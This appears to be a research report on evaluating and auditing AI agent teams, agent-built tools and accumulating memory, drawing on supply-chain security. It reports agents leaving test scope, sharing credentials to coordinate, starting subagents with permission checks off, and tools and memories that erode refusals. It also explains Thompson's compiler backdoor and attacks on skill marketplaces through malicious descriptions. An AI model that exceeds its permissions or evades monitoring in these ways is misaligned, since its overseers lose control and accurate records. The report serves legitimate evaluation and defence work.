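The teams get fewer attempts, but each attempt is much better. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it gains nothing from variation. Its members also tend to copy one another and settle on one solution.

There is little evidence about very large teams. Wang and colleagues ran between one and five teams of each larger size, and in the biggest teams the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, which may have made cooperation harder. The main comparison is stronger and includes a cybersecurity task, on which teams also did better. The researchers warn that evaluations of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do.

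*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence in the other direction. It compares one coordinator serving several people with a team in which each person has a separate agent. The team did worse in all four environments tested. In one, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team without messaging achieved 7%. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

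These agents worked for different people with competing requests, so the results don't show that a team with one shared goal would fail in the same way. The results are more relevant to how the pipeline agent deals with the finance agent than to how it deals with its own subagents.

Much of the loss also came from how the teams were set up. In group orders and bookings, special requests were almost always sent to the agent placing the order, but the message entered that agent's context before it committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% in a plain rerun. In a clinic-scheduling environment, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A poor team score can therefore reflect under-elicitation,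 as can a poor score for a single agent.

In the studies where teams did best, the agents could check whether a new result was better than the last one. Park and colleagues found that teams did no better than independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where such feedback is less reliable. The pipeline agent often can't tell whether a load was correct either, so its owner should not assume that more subagents will help.

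### How deep delegation may go

If each of the pipeline agent's eight subagents could start eight more, there would be 72 subagents after two levels and 584 after three. The evaluator therefore needs to limit the total number of agents as well as the depth. The harness should enforce both limits, since Anthropic has seen Mythos start subagents with their permission checks turned off.

Information can also get lost at each extra level. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this loss against the main benefit of delegation: a new agent starts without a long conversation to keep track of. In their illustrative example, each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%. If that held for every instruction sent down and every report sent back, one level of delegation would lower the chance of success by about 4%, and three levels by about 11%.

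Delegation can still be worthwhile on long jobs. Anchan and Sen had agents reconcile a financial ledger, with each agent handling five steps and then passing a summary to the next. From separate measurements, they predicted that this would beat a single agent on jobs longer than about 10 steps, and it did at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps). However, these agents worked in a line, so we can conclude little from the experiment about agents that manage other managers.

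Some evidence suggests that even one manager can make a team worse. When Wang and colleagues replaced the shared forum with an agent that assigned all the work, teams did worse than independent agents on all three reported tasks. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. The agents used the same fairly small model on all three tasks, and a stronger one might manage better. A product test should use as many levels of agents as the product allows. When searching for the strongest possible team, it makes sense to try one without a manager before adding levels.

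### What happens to the odds when agents share findings

Suppose that one run succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time. If 100 runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. The calculation assumes that every run has the same 2% chance whatever happens in the others. Once the runs share results, the true figure can be much lower or much higher.

It is lower if the agents tend to fail together. Imagine that the first post on a shared forum sends all 100 agents down one of two routes, with equal probability. One route gives each agent a 4% chance of success, and the other is a dead end. Each agent still succeeds 2% of the time on average, but the chance of at least one success falls to

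½ × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.49

If all the agents copied a single attempt exactly, it would be 2%.

Agents running the same model can behave alike even when they don't copy each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Putting each run on its own machine stops the agents from communicating, but it doesn't remove habits they share.

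Sharing can also raise the odds, because one agent can start from another's partial success. Park and colleagues found an example in an ARC-AGI-3 game that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to finish in any of 64 solo attempts. The true solo success rate could still be as high as about 4.6% (at 95% confidence), in which case at least one of five independent agents would succeed about 21% of the time. Teams of five succeeded in 65% of their 20 trials, a rate that could not have been predicted from the solo results.

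Shared findings also distort the single-run success rate. If one agent solves the task and posts the solution, and 29 others copy it, the test records 30 successes in 100 runs. Reporting that a single agent succeeds 30% of the time would be a mistake, because only one of those 30 agents solved the task without help. When agents communicate, each team should be counted as one observation, so 30 teams of five provide 30 observations rather than 150.

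Whether to allow sharing depends on the claim, as with the rest of the boundary. An estimate of what one agent can do requires complete isolation, and a product test should follow the product's rules. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator should test both isolated agents and teams.

### When a single-agent test becomes a team test

Agents sometimes share resources with each other without permission. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 122 cybersecurity test runs and found 10 in which an agent had acted outside the intended scope. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes one agent that publicly posted its account credentials for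 other agents on the same test and later left instructions for coordinating. Anderson reports that Mythos 5 agents did use accounts that others had created. OpenAI's agents also found a way to exchange messages during the July 2026 incident.

A password or access key created in one run and used in another is close to proof that the runs are linked. Matching file names are much weaker evidence, as the 18 identical branch names show. Runs may also be linked if an agent mentions its "peers", opens a file its own run did not create, or suddenly tries a method that worked in another run a few minutes earlier. If later runs succeed more often than earlier ones, the evaluator should check whether something survived between them. A bill for more tokens than the transcripts contain suggests that an agent started subagents that nobody recorded.

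Evaluators can check for most of these signs if they keep the following records for every run, including runs that are supposed to involve only one agent.

| What to log | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each agent and its parent, with the model and permissions it used | Who delegated to whom, how deep delegation went, and whose ability produced the result |
| Each instruction sent to a subagent and each result returned | Whether harmless-looking pieces add up to a harmful task |
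| Every message, with the time it was sent and the time it entered the recipient's context | Whether a finding could have influenced another agent's decision |
| Every read and write of a shared file, account or package | Links between agents that never message each other directly |
| Total tokens, cost and time for all agents, including failed ones | Whether the team and its baseline had comparable budgets |

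Suppose these records show that 12 of 100 supposedly separate runs used the same leaked account. An evaluator making a claim about a single agent should discard those 12 runs and repeat them in isolation. The original 12 are still useful evidence of what an attacker could do with the model, but they count as one result from a team of agents.

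## Tracing agent-built code with software supply chain methods

Agents influence each other through code as well as messages. The pipeline agent's date reader is in the package store, and the finance agent uses it. If the date reader misreads some dates, the company will want to know which model wrote it, what the agent had read beforehand, who checked it, and which other tools share the mistake. Nobody watched the agent write it, so the company will have to rely on records.

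Software companies have had this problem for decades, because most programs contain code that someone else wrote and packaged. A program's supply chain consists of the people, tools and services it passes through before reaching the user. Engineers have developed several methods for checking this chain.

### Why reading the code is not enough

Reading a program's source code, the text that programmers write, may not reveal everything the program does, because computers often run a translation of that text made by another program, called a compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a compiler can add an attack that appears in nobody's source code.

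The first step is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also carry and copy any amount of extra text.

In the second step, a compiler contains information that isn't in its source code. Thompson's example is `\v`, which stands for the vertical tab character. A programmer first writes into the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11, then compiles that version and installs it. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates it to 11. Each new compiler inherits the number from the one before, even though it no longer appears in the source.

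The third step replaces this harmless fact with an attack. Thompson changed the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that opened any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted both changes, using the self-copying trick from the first step. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both changes from the source. The source of both programs was now clean, but every new compiler and login program still contained the attack.

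Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had read about the attack in an Air Force review of an older operating system, and he tried it on another group at Bell Labs, who never found out.

The best-known reply is diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer posted the idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010, first published in 2005). Suppose an auditor suspects compiler A and has the source code s that supposedly produced it, along with an unrelated compiler T.

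1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, something such as a timestamp may be varying between builds, and the auditor has to fix that first.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B. Its bytes will differ from A's, because T translates differently, but it should behave as A is supposed to.
3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

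If c(s, X) means the result of compiling s with X, the test is whether

c(s, c(s, T)) = A

Compiler A plays no part in producing C, so it can't insert anything into it. If A contains hidden code, C will lack it and the two files will differ. T can contain other attacks, as long as it doesn't contain the same attack on A. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) added a formal proof and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

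A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, s. Any malicious code in s will also be in both A and C, so someone still has to read s. After a match, that reading is worth doing because it can reveal what is in the compiler.

Most tools that agents write are scripts, so a reviewer can read what will run. But Thompson's problem still applies to whatever produced the script. Suppose the pipeline agent has a tool called `make_reader`, which drafts a file reader from a sample file. A fault in `make_reader` would end up in every reader it drafted. Repairing `make_reader` would not fix those readers, and a reviewer who looked only at the repaired version would miss the fault.

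Wheeler describes a deliberate form of this, the "pop-up" attack. The attacker puts malicious code into one version of a compiler's source and removes it from the next, but the malicious version has already been used to build its successor. Defenders therefore need to examine every version, since the first and last may both look clean. Similarly, if an agent changes its harness, builds some tools and then changes the harness back, comparing only the first and last harness would miss the version that built the tools.

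Double-compiling works poorly for agents because it requires the same source to give the same result every time, and two models given the same request will almost certainly write different programs. The company could have a second model write its own date reader and compare the two readers on many files. This would catch ordinary mistakes, but it would be a weak test for code that misbehaves only on a secret trigger. Wheeler considers random testing of compilers against each other extremely unlikely to find Thompson's kind of attack.

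### What each method proves

Nearly all supply chain methods use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash when a modern hash function is used.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, a company can search its lists instead of inspecting every program. The list may be incomplete, and listing a component doesn't show that it is safe. For the date reader, an ordinary list would include a date library and the other tools it calls. It would usually leave out the supplier files that the agent studied and the prompt it was following, although either could cause a mistake.

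Pinning fixes the exact version, and preferably the hash, of each component. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, which writes a lockfile containing the hash of every skill an agent uses. The installer recalculates each hash and treats a mismatch as a sign of tampering. Pinning proves that today's file is the one somebody chose earlier, whether or not that was a good choice. It also delays repairs, since a pinned tool keeps using the old version of a library after the library's maintainers fix a bug. The finance agent should still pin the date reader. Otherwise, the finance reports may change whenever the pipeline agent revises the tool, without anyone in finance deciding that they should.

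A digital signature proves that whoever controls a particular secret key approved exactly this file, but not that they read it or that it is still the right version to use. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) includes an attack in which someone replaces a repaired skill with an older, vulnerable version whose signature is still valid. For the date reader, the value of a signature depends largely on who controls the key. If the agent does, an attacker who takes over the agent through a malicious supplier file can get their own code signed. If a separate service signs tools only after tests and a review, the signature is evidence that those checks took place.

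An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software, and in-toto is an open framework for making and checking such statements. Each attestation identifies a file by its hash and contains a claim of a stated type, for example that a certain service built the file or that certain tests passed. The project's owner can also sign a list of the required steps and who may perform each. Someone checking the result can then confirm that the file leaving one step is the same one entering the next, which would expose a swap between testing and packaging.

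None of this shows that anyone did a step well. A statement that 31 tests passed can be true even if the tests check nothing important. For the date reader, the owner could require different keys for writing and reviewing. Two subagents with separate keys would satisfy that rule, but they might run the same model and miss the same mistakes.

A build is reproducible if anybody can use the same source, tools and instructions to get an identical package. Several organizations can build the package independently and compare hashes, so users don't have to trust a single build service. This comparison wouldn't detect Thompson's attack if they all used the same corrupted compiler. The company can fairly easily make the packaging of the date reader reproducible, but it can't make the writing of the code reproducible, because the model would probably produce different code on a second attempt.

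SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for grading how well a producer protects this process. It relies on provenance, a record of where software came from and how it was made. The *Build* track in version 1.2 has four levels. The last column applies them to the date reader.

| Level | Requirement | Protects against | For the date reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing | The agent packages the tool on its own machine and keeps no record |
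| L1 | Provenance showing how the package was built | Mistakes and missing documentation | A build record exists, but the agent might be able to edit it |
| L2 | A hosted platform builds the package and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | A company service packages the tool and signs the record |
| L3 | The platform is also hardened | Tampering during the build | Code from the agent can't interfere with the service while it works |

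SLSA's L0 is intended for development and test builds that run on the machine that made them. An agent that saves a script to its own disk and runs it the next night is also at L0, although it is doing production work. Bhardwaj refers to SLSA levels 1 to 4, a scheme that version 1.0 replaced.

A package can reach Build L3 and still contain a bad program, because the build track covers only what happens after someone has written the source. Version 1.2 of SLSA therefore also has a Source Track. Its Level 2 focuses on keeping a history of changes, and its Level 3 focuses on continuously enforcing technical controls over them.

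### Where agents don't fit

SLSA's higher build levels depend on separating the author of the code from the service that builds it, so that the service can give independent evidence about what it built. If an agent writes the code, edits the build instructions, runs the build and saves the record, the record is only the agent's own account of its work.

The company can restore the separation by moving the build to a service that the agent can't change. But building a script is little more than copying files into a package, so an L3 build would protect a step where little can go wrong and leave out the step where the model decided what the code should do. It makes more sense to treat the whole run that produced the tool as the build and record what went into it. The recorder has to be something the agent can't tamper with, so the harness can't do the recording in a system like the Darwin Gödel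 Machine, where agents edit their own harness.

The Source Track has a similar difficulty. In a draft of SLSA, the organization that owns a code repository sets the rules for accepting changes and administers the controls that enforce them. If the pipeline agent has administrator rights over its own tool library, it can change the rules for accepting its own tools, so the company would need to keep those rights for itself.

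Even a perfect record of origin is not evidence of safety. Badhe and colleagues tested checks that a skill library could run before accepting a submission, using 35 malicious skills and 10 harmless ones. One set of rules checked the signature, publisher, version number and hash, and searched for known dangerous commands. It admitted 52.9% of the malicious skills. A language model that looked for contradictions between a skill's description, permissions and instructions admitted 42.9%, or 15 of the 35, which matches the number of skills with structural faults, such as a missing signature or an altered file. Together, the two methods admitted 7.9% of the malicious skills, but they also rejected two of the 10 harmless ones.

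These are rough results from a small test, and neither 52.9% nor 7.9% corresponds to a whole number of skills out of 35. But the two methods catch different things, so a company that already checks signatures still has good reason to check what its tools do.

A further problem is that plain language can change an agent's behaviour even when no code changes. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, point out that a model treats a tool's description as trusted context, so someone who controls the wording can steer the model. Badhe and colleagues found evidence of this when they tested how an agent chooses among skills. The agent chose a malicious skill with fake endorsements in its description 68 times out of 149, and one that merely copied a legitimate skill's description 16 times out of 162.

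A hash would reveal a change in the wording, but not whether the change mattered. Replacing "reject rows with unreadable dates" with "skip rows with unreadable dates" changes one word and could lose records every night. Different versions of a model may also interpret the same instructions differently, as Bhardwaj notes. After a model update, a skill could therefore behave differently even though its file, hash and signature had not changed.

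Badhe and colleagues also tried to detect harmful updates automatically. They took 100 real skills and created a harmless and a malicious update for each. Comparing publishers, dependencies, permissions and tools caught 80 of the malicious updates. The other 20 had new instructions but kept nearly the same description. A program that scored the similarity between the old and new instructions caught all 20, but at its strictest setting the whole system also flagged 37 of the 100 harmless updates. A looser setting still caught every attack and flagged only five harmless updates.

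That result probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers compared the settings on the same updates they used to report the results, and the attacks were obvious. None of the 20 rewritten instructions scored above 0.46 for similarity, and even the looser setting flagged anything below 0.70. A long file with only "reject" changed to "skip" would probably score much higher and pass.

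### Methods designed for agents

Attacks on skill marketplaces have made these problems urgent. Bhardwaj reports that in early 2026 the company Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 skills on OpenClaw's marketplace were malicious, and that 335 of those came from a single campaign.

SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's program, compares what a skill declares with what it appears to do. If a skill declares that it only reads files but its code contains a web address, SkillFortify infers that it also needs the network and reports a violation. Bhardwaj proves that when the program finds no violation, the operations it examined can't exceed the declared permissions. The proof doesn't cover operations that appear only when the skill runs, such as a command assembled from fragments, or how a model will interpret the skill's instructions.

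In a test, SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. But Bhardwaj generated all the skills with a program and gave the harmless ones no suspicious features, whereas real harmless skills often run commands and use the network. All 250 detections came from matching known patterns. A more elaborate analysis, which looked for encoded data together with an outside network address, found nothing more. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that SkillFortify recognizes familiar attacks, but weak evidence about new ones.

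SkillFortify caught none of the eight cases of dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the same name as a company's private one so that the installer might fetch the wrong copy. This attack could also target agents that build tools. For example, each of the pipeline agent's 40 tools has a private name that an outsider could register publicly. Detecting the attack requires a list of who owns each name, which a scanner can't get by inspecting a single file.

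*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extends the bill of materials to agents with a program that reads an agent application's source code and lists its agents, prompts, models, tools and memory stores. The program also lists the links between them, such as which agent can call which tool and which agents share a memory. Those links are the main advance over a plain inventory. If an application contains an email tool and an agent that reads messages from strangers, the danger depends on whether the agent can use the tool.

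The researchers ran AgentFlow and three existing programs on 100 open-source projects. AgentFlow completed 98 and recorded 2,295 components and 1,008 links. One existing program listed 3,615 components, mostly models and software packages, but no links. Another found 141 components and 22 links. The paper is inconsistent about the third, Drako, describing its output as having no explicit links in the text but listing 107 in the results table. These figures count what each program listed, not how much of it was correct.

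Wang and colleagues did check accuracy in a second test, which used the links to search for paths from a prompt to a sensitive tool, such as one that sends data or runs commands. They found such paths in 238 of 5,399 projects. Two authors inspected 100 of the program's reports and found that 73 described real vulnerabilities. They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. At this level of accuracy, an auditor can use the program to decide where to look first, but not to clear an agent.

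AgentFlow analyses an application's source code, and Wang and colleagues exclude general products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw from its scope. Relying on source code is a serious limitation for an agent that builds tools, because a list drawn from the pipeline agent's original source would omit all 40 tools it built. The company would have to produce a new list from the agent's current state whenever the agent saved or changed something.

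### A provenance record for the date reader

A provenance record describes how one tool was made, unlike a bill of materials, which describes what the agent has now. This made-up example covers the current version of the date reader.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | `date_reader`, version 3, with its hash |
| Written | During task 96, by the main agent |
| Model version | The exact version in use since installation, with its settings |
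| Harness version | Production release 12, with a hash of its prompts and permission rules |
| Prompt | A hash of everything the model had in its context, including two memory notes; the full text is in a restricted archive |
| Inputs read | Sample files from three suppliers, each with its hash |
| Parent tools | Made with `make_reader` 2; calls `open_file` 4 |
| Outside packages | One date library, pinned by version and hash |
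| Tests passed | 31 written by the agent, and 12 written by the data team using files the agent had not seen |
| Reviewer | A named data engineer, who read the code of version 3 |
| Expiry | 90 days after the review, or sooner if the model, the harness or a parent tool changes |
| Signature | From the company's build service, using a key that the agent can't reach |

The harness can fill in most of this automatically, because the agent reads every file and calls every tool through it. The pipeline agent can't edit its own harness, so these entries are reasonably trustworthy. The reviewer's name and the data team's test results should come from systems that the agent can't write to. The model could also explain why it wrote the tool, which might help a reviewer, but an auditor shouldn't treat that explanation as evidence of how the tool was made.

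The record separates the two sets of tests because the agent's own tests may share the tool's mistakes. The prompt goes into an archive because it may contain suppliers' prices, and the hash lets an auditor confirm that nobody has altered the archived copy. None of this requires a new standard. SLSA recommends a provenance format but doesn't require it. It also has a common way to express "verified properties" that don't belong to any of its tracks, and a reviewer's approval could be one of them.

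Nobody could use the record to recreate the date reader exactly, because the same prompt might produce different code and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

### Finding everything descended from a faulty tool

Suppose an auditor finds that version 2 of `make_reader` drafts faulty code, which silently repeats the date from the row above when it can't read a date. The agent corrected this in version 3, but it had already used version 2 to make other tools.

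The auditor starts with a set containing only the faulty version, then repeatedly adds every tool that has a parent in the set:

F₀ = {`make_reader` 2}

Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ plus every tool version with at least one parent in Fₖ

The search ends when a round adds nothing.

| Round | Tools added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `date_reader` 3, `price_reader` 1, `returns_reader` 2 | The agent made all three with `make_reader` 2 |
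| 2 | `nightly_load` 5, `supplier_report` 1 | The first calls `date_reader` and `price_reader`; the second calls `returns_reader` |
| 3 | `stock_report` 1 | The agent made it by adapting `supplier_report` |
| 4 | None | |

The search finds six of the agent's other tools. Bhardwaj describes a similar search for skills, which works backwards from a vulnerable skill to everything that depends on it. Here that search would have found nothing in the first round and stopped, because no tool calls `make_reader` at runtime. Like Thompson's compiler, `make_reader` did its damage at build time and isn't a component of the finished tools. The auditor can find its descendants only because the record also lists the tools that the agent used to make each tool.

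The type of link also determines the repair. Correcting `date_reader` will make `nightly_load` work properly, unless someone has pinned it to version 3. `date_reader` has its own copy of the bad code, so the agent has to rebuild or edit it even after correcting `make_reader`.

A tool can descend from `make_reader` 2 without having the fault. `price_reader` may never handle a date. The auditor can suspend all six tools and give each a file with one unreadable date, which would probably sort them out within an hour. (Experiments on how often agent-made tools have such flaws, and limits on where the tools may run, bear on how urgent this is.)

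The fault in `date_reader` 3 can affect data as well as tools. The package store's download log records that the finance agent installed this version, so the auditor has to check that copy and anything the finance agent built with it. The auditor can use the pipeline agent's run logs to find which nightly loads used the faulty version, and therefore which database rows may have the wrong date. This works only if the logs record each tool's version as well as its name.

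The hardest decision is which tools to count as a new tool's parents. An agent may look at several old tools before writing a new one, and may borrow an idea from any of them. If the company counts every tool that appeared in the prompt, and the agent usually reads its whole library, then almost every tool will count as a descendant of every earlier one and the search will flag nearly everything. Counting only the tools that other tools call would have missed `make_reader`. A sensible compromise is to search first through the tools the agent called or used to make the new one, and then, if the fault is serious, through those whose code it opened while writing.

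Tools without records need testing regardless of what the search finds, because nobody can tell what they were derived from. If the company starts keeping records only after task 200, it has to test all 40 tools.

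## Auditing an agent whose tools and memory accumulate

Suppose a security firm audited the pipeline agent on the day the company installed it. The firm made 100 risky requests, such as asking the agent to email one supplier's prices to another, and the agent refused nearly all of them. After 200 tasks, the model and the harness are the same, but the agent has 40 tools and a store of notes that the firm never saw. If one note records that a manager was pleased when the agent sent a price list to an outside accountant, the agent may treat that as a precedent. The audit results may therefore no longer apply to the agent that loads the company's data every night.

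Ordinary work can be enough to cause such a change. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models experience of harmless tasks and then tested them on harmful requests. The models' weights didn't change, but all seven did worse on all three sets of requests. On BrowserART, which tests misuse of a web browser, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a version of the experiment where GPT-4o reached 51%, replacing its memories with extra instructions of the same length brought it back to 38%. This suggests that the increase came from the content of the memories, which recorded how to complete tasks but included no reasons to stop, rather than from the longer prompt.

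### How to audit the accumulated state

The audit has five steps.

1. Copy everything the agent has accumulated, including tools, notes, settings and scheduled jobs, and set up a fresh installation of the same version beside it.
2. Give both copies the same requests, restoring each copy after every run.
3. Inspect the tools and notes one at a time, starting with any that lack a provenance record.
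4. Test tools in combination.
5. Repeat the tests as the agent's state grows, and keep every copy.

In the second step, the auditor compares the results request by request. Suppose 14 of the firm's 100 requests change from refused to accepted once the agent has its accumulated state, and two change the other way. If the state made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The notes and tools that the agent used on those 14 requests are the likely causes, so the auditor can look there.

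*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of an agent's skill library from the rest of its state. The agent works through 18 tasks in blocks of three, alternately malicious and harmless, and updates the library after each block. The test then wipes everything except the library and gives the agent three harmless tasks, so any new harm on those tasks must come through the library. The researchers tried 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods, and recorded separately whether the library contained an unsafe skill, whether the agent retrieved it, and whether harm followed. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them and 15 did harm. An auditor who counted only harmful outcomes would have passed six combinations with unsafe skills still in their libraries.

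When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience makes agents less safe, but their final test used harmful requests, whereas Mao and colleagues' used ordinary work. Together, the results suggest that harmless experience makes an agent more likely to comply with a harmful request but seldom makes it do harm unasked. The pipeline agent's auditor should therefore test it on both risky requests and normal nightly loads. All of Mao and colleagues' agents ran the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so their rates may not apply to other models.

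Auditors need to ask different questions about notes than about code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a taxonomy of these risks, describes EAL-Bench, a benchmark that examines how false memories of authorization can lead agents to take unauthorized actions. An auditor can search the pipeline agent's notes for recorded permissions, then check each one with the person who supposedly gave it.

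### The misevolution experiments

Shao and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments on "misevolution", their term for how agents go wrong as they change themselves. Their main results concern tools, outside code, memory and workflow. They also found that models became less safe when they trained themselves, but this doesn't apply to the pipeline agent because its model is frozen.

The tool tests used 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a known type of software vulnerability. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an archive into a folder and may save a tool for doing so. It then unpacks a second archive, which might contain a file path that leads outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The saved tool was itself flawed in 34.5% of cases, and in the other 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically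 by leaving out a security check. An auditor who only read the tools' code would therefore have missed nearly half of the unsafe outcomes.

A tool that works in one setting can fail when an agent reuses it in another. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of fields such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

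The 65.5% unsafe rate is a rough estimate. Each model was tested on only 25 cases, and a typical score of 17 unsafe outcomes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 85%, so the differences between models mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest unsafe rate of the models tested, also judged the outcomes. The researchers chose the tasks to expose vulnerabilities, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. The figure also doesn't measure how much harm reuse adds, since an agent that wrote new code for the second task might make the same mistakes.

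To test how agents handle outside code, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of the samples, and the two worst refused one each. Adding an instruction to assess each project and reject unsafe ones raised Qwen's refusal rate to 69.0%, but the model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples. A company that adopts such an instruction should check how many harmless projects its agent now refuses.

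The memory result came from a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through three rounds of software repair and summarized what had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before the repair work, and 54.4% with its summaries in the prompt. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the lost refusals became working attacks. The change is striking, but it comes from one agent with one model.

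In a second memory experiment, agents received a history of past actions and ratings before answering a new query. From one history, a customer service agent could learn that refunds earn good ratings and then offer refunds nobody requested. In a medical case, an agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Seven models acted unsafely in an average of 71.8% of the 40 cases with the history, and in none without it. The experiment is good evidence that a misleading memory can do damage, but because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, it doesn't show how often agents acquire such memories.

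A program called AFlow ran for 20 rounds to improve a system's workflow, the order of steps in which it writes code, using only scores on programming problems as its measure. The system's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generates three answers and chooses among them, and the last step tends to choose the most detailed one. Given a harmless simulation of an attack and a working version, it chose the working version. An auditor would be unlikely to find this fault by reading the workflow, because generating several answers and choosing one looks harmless.

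### Newer models

The models in those experiments are all from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the tool and memory tests on 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Unsafe tool reuse ranged from 24% to 56% and averaged about 43%. The models accepted between 82% and 95% of the malicious GitHub projects.

The paper notes that every model scored zero on tool reuse before the agents started saving tools. That baseline is uninformative because the measure counts only reuse of saved tools, so an agent with none can't score above zero, however careless it is.

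The memory results varied more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in all 40 cases, with or without a misleading history. The other ten models all became less safe with a misleading history, and their unsafe rates in customer service rose from 0–10% to 90–100%. In sales, those ten were unsafe in 40–80% of cases even without any history, whereas the original study had found a rate of zero. So some of the results must depend on details of the models, the cases or the judging.

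This replication is good evidence that the problem outlasted one generation of models, but weaker evidence that the original measurements were sound, because it used the same test design and AI judge. Developers have since released much stronger models, whose rates could be quite different.

### Does a tool library only ever grow?

In their June 2026 survey, Lin and colleagues argue that these problems build up through a "capability ratchet". An agent keeps tools that help it finish tasks, including dangerous ones. Tools that only perform safety checks slow the agent down, so it may drop them for faster alternatives. Each new tool can also be combined with any tool already in the library. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may each be safe alone, but an agent can use them together to send confidential files out of the company.

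Lin and colleagues say that agents "almost never" give up capabilities, but they offer little direct evidence. Their case study compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, neither of which lets saved skills or memories expire. They cite Shao and colleagues for the claim that agents lose safety tools, but those experiments did not test which tools agents drop. They also report that agents make and reuse vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases. The same figure appears in the introduction to Shao and colleagues' paper, but it is the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight models.

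Other studies give mixed evidence on whether libraries shrink. Zhou and colleagues could confirm removal in only eight of 30 methods. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that could remove harmful skills but rarely did. Most removals happened because the library had reached its size limit. The library later grew past that limit because too many of its skills were protected from removal.

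The system in *SkillFlow* (2026) created about 63 skills and ended with 11. In *Selm* (2026), adding five skills to a library of five did not change an agent's accuracy on spreadsheet tasks. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added two more skills and marked down four poor ones.

So the claim that agents almost never remove tools is too strong, but a narrower version holds up better. These systems judge skills mainly by how much they help, so a useful tool that quietly leaks data could survive every round of pruning. If the company wants the pipeline agent to remove dangerous tools, it has to check them for danger separately.

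### 780 pairs

The claim about combinations has firmer support. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden capability and still reach it together. This happens when the forbidden capability requires two others at once and each agent has one of them. The proof shows that checking every part cannot guarantee that the whole is safe, but it doesn't establish how often safe parts form an unsafe whole.

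In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often individually safe skills on OpenClaw's marketplace become risky when combined. A scanner cleared 651 of 1,520 skills as individually safe, and the researchers then checked all 211,575 pairs of those skills. The scanner flagged 22% of the pairs, most often because one skill could read files and the other could use the network. People then reviewed a sample of 200 flagged combinations with help from two language models, and the results implied that about 18% of all flagged combinations were real risks. On the researchers' assumptions, roughly 4% of all pairs are risky.

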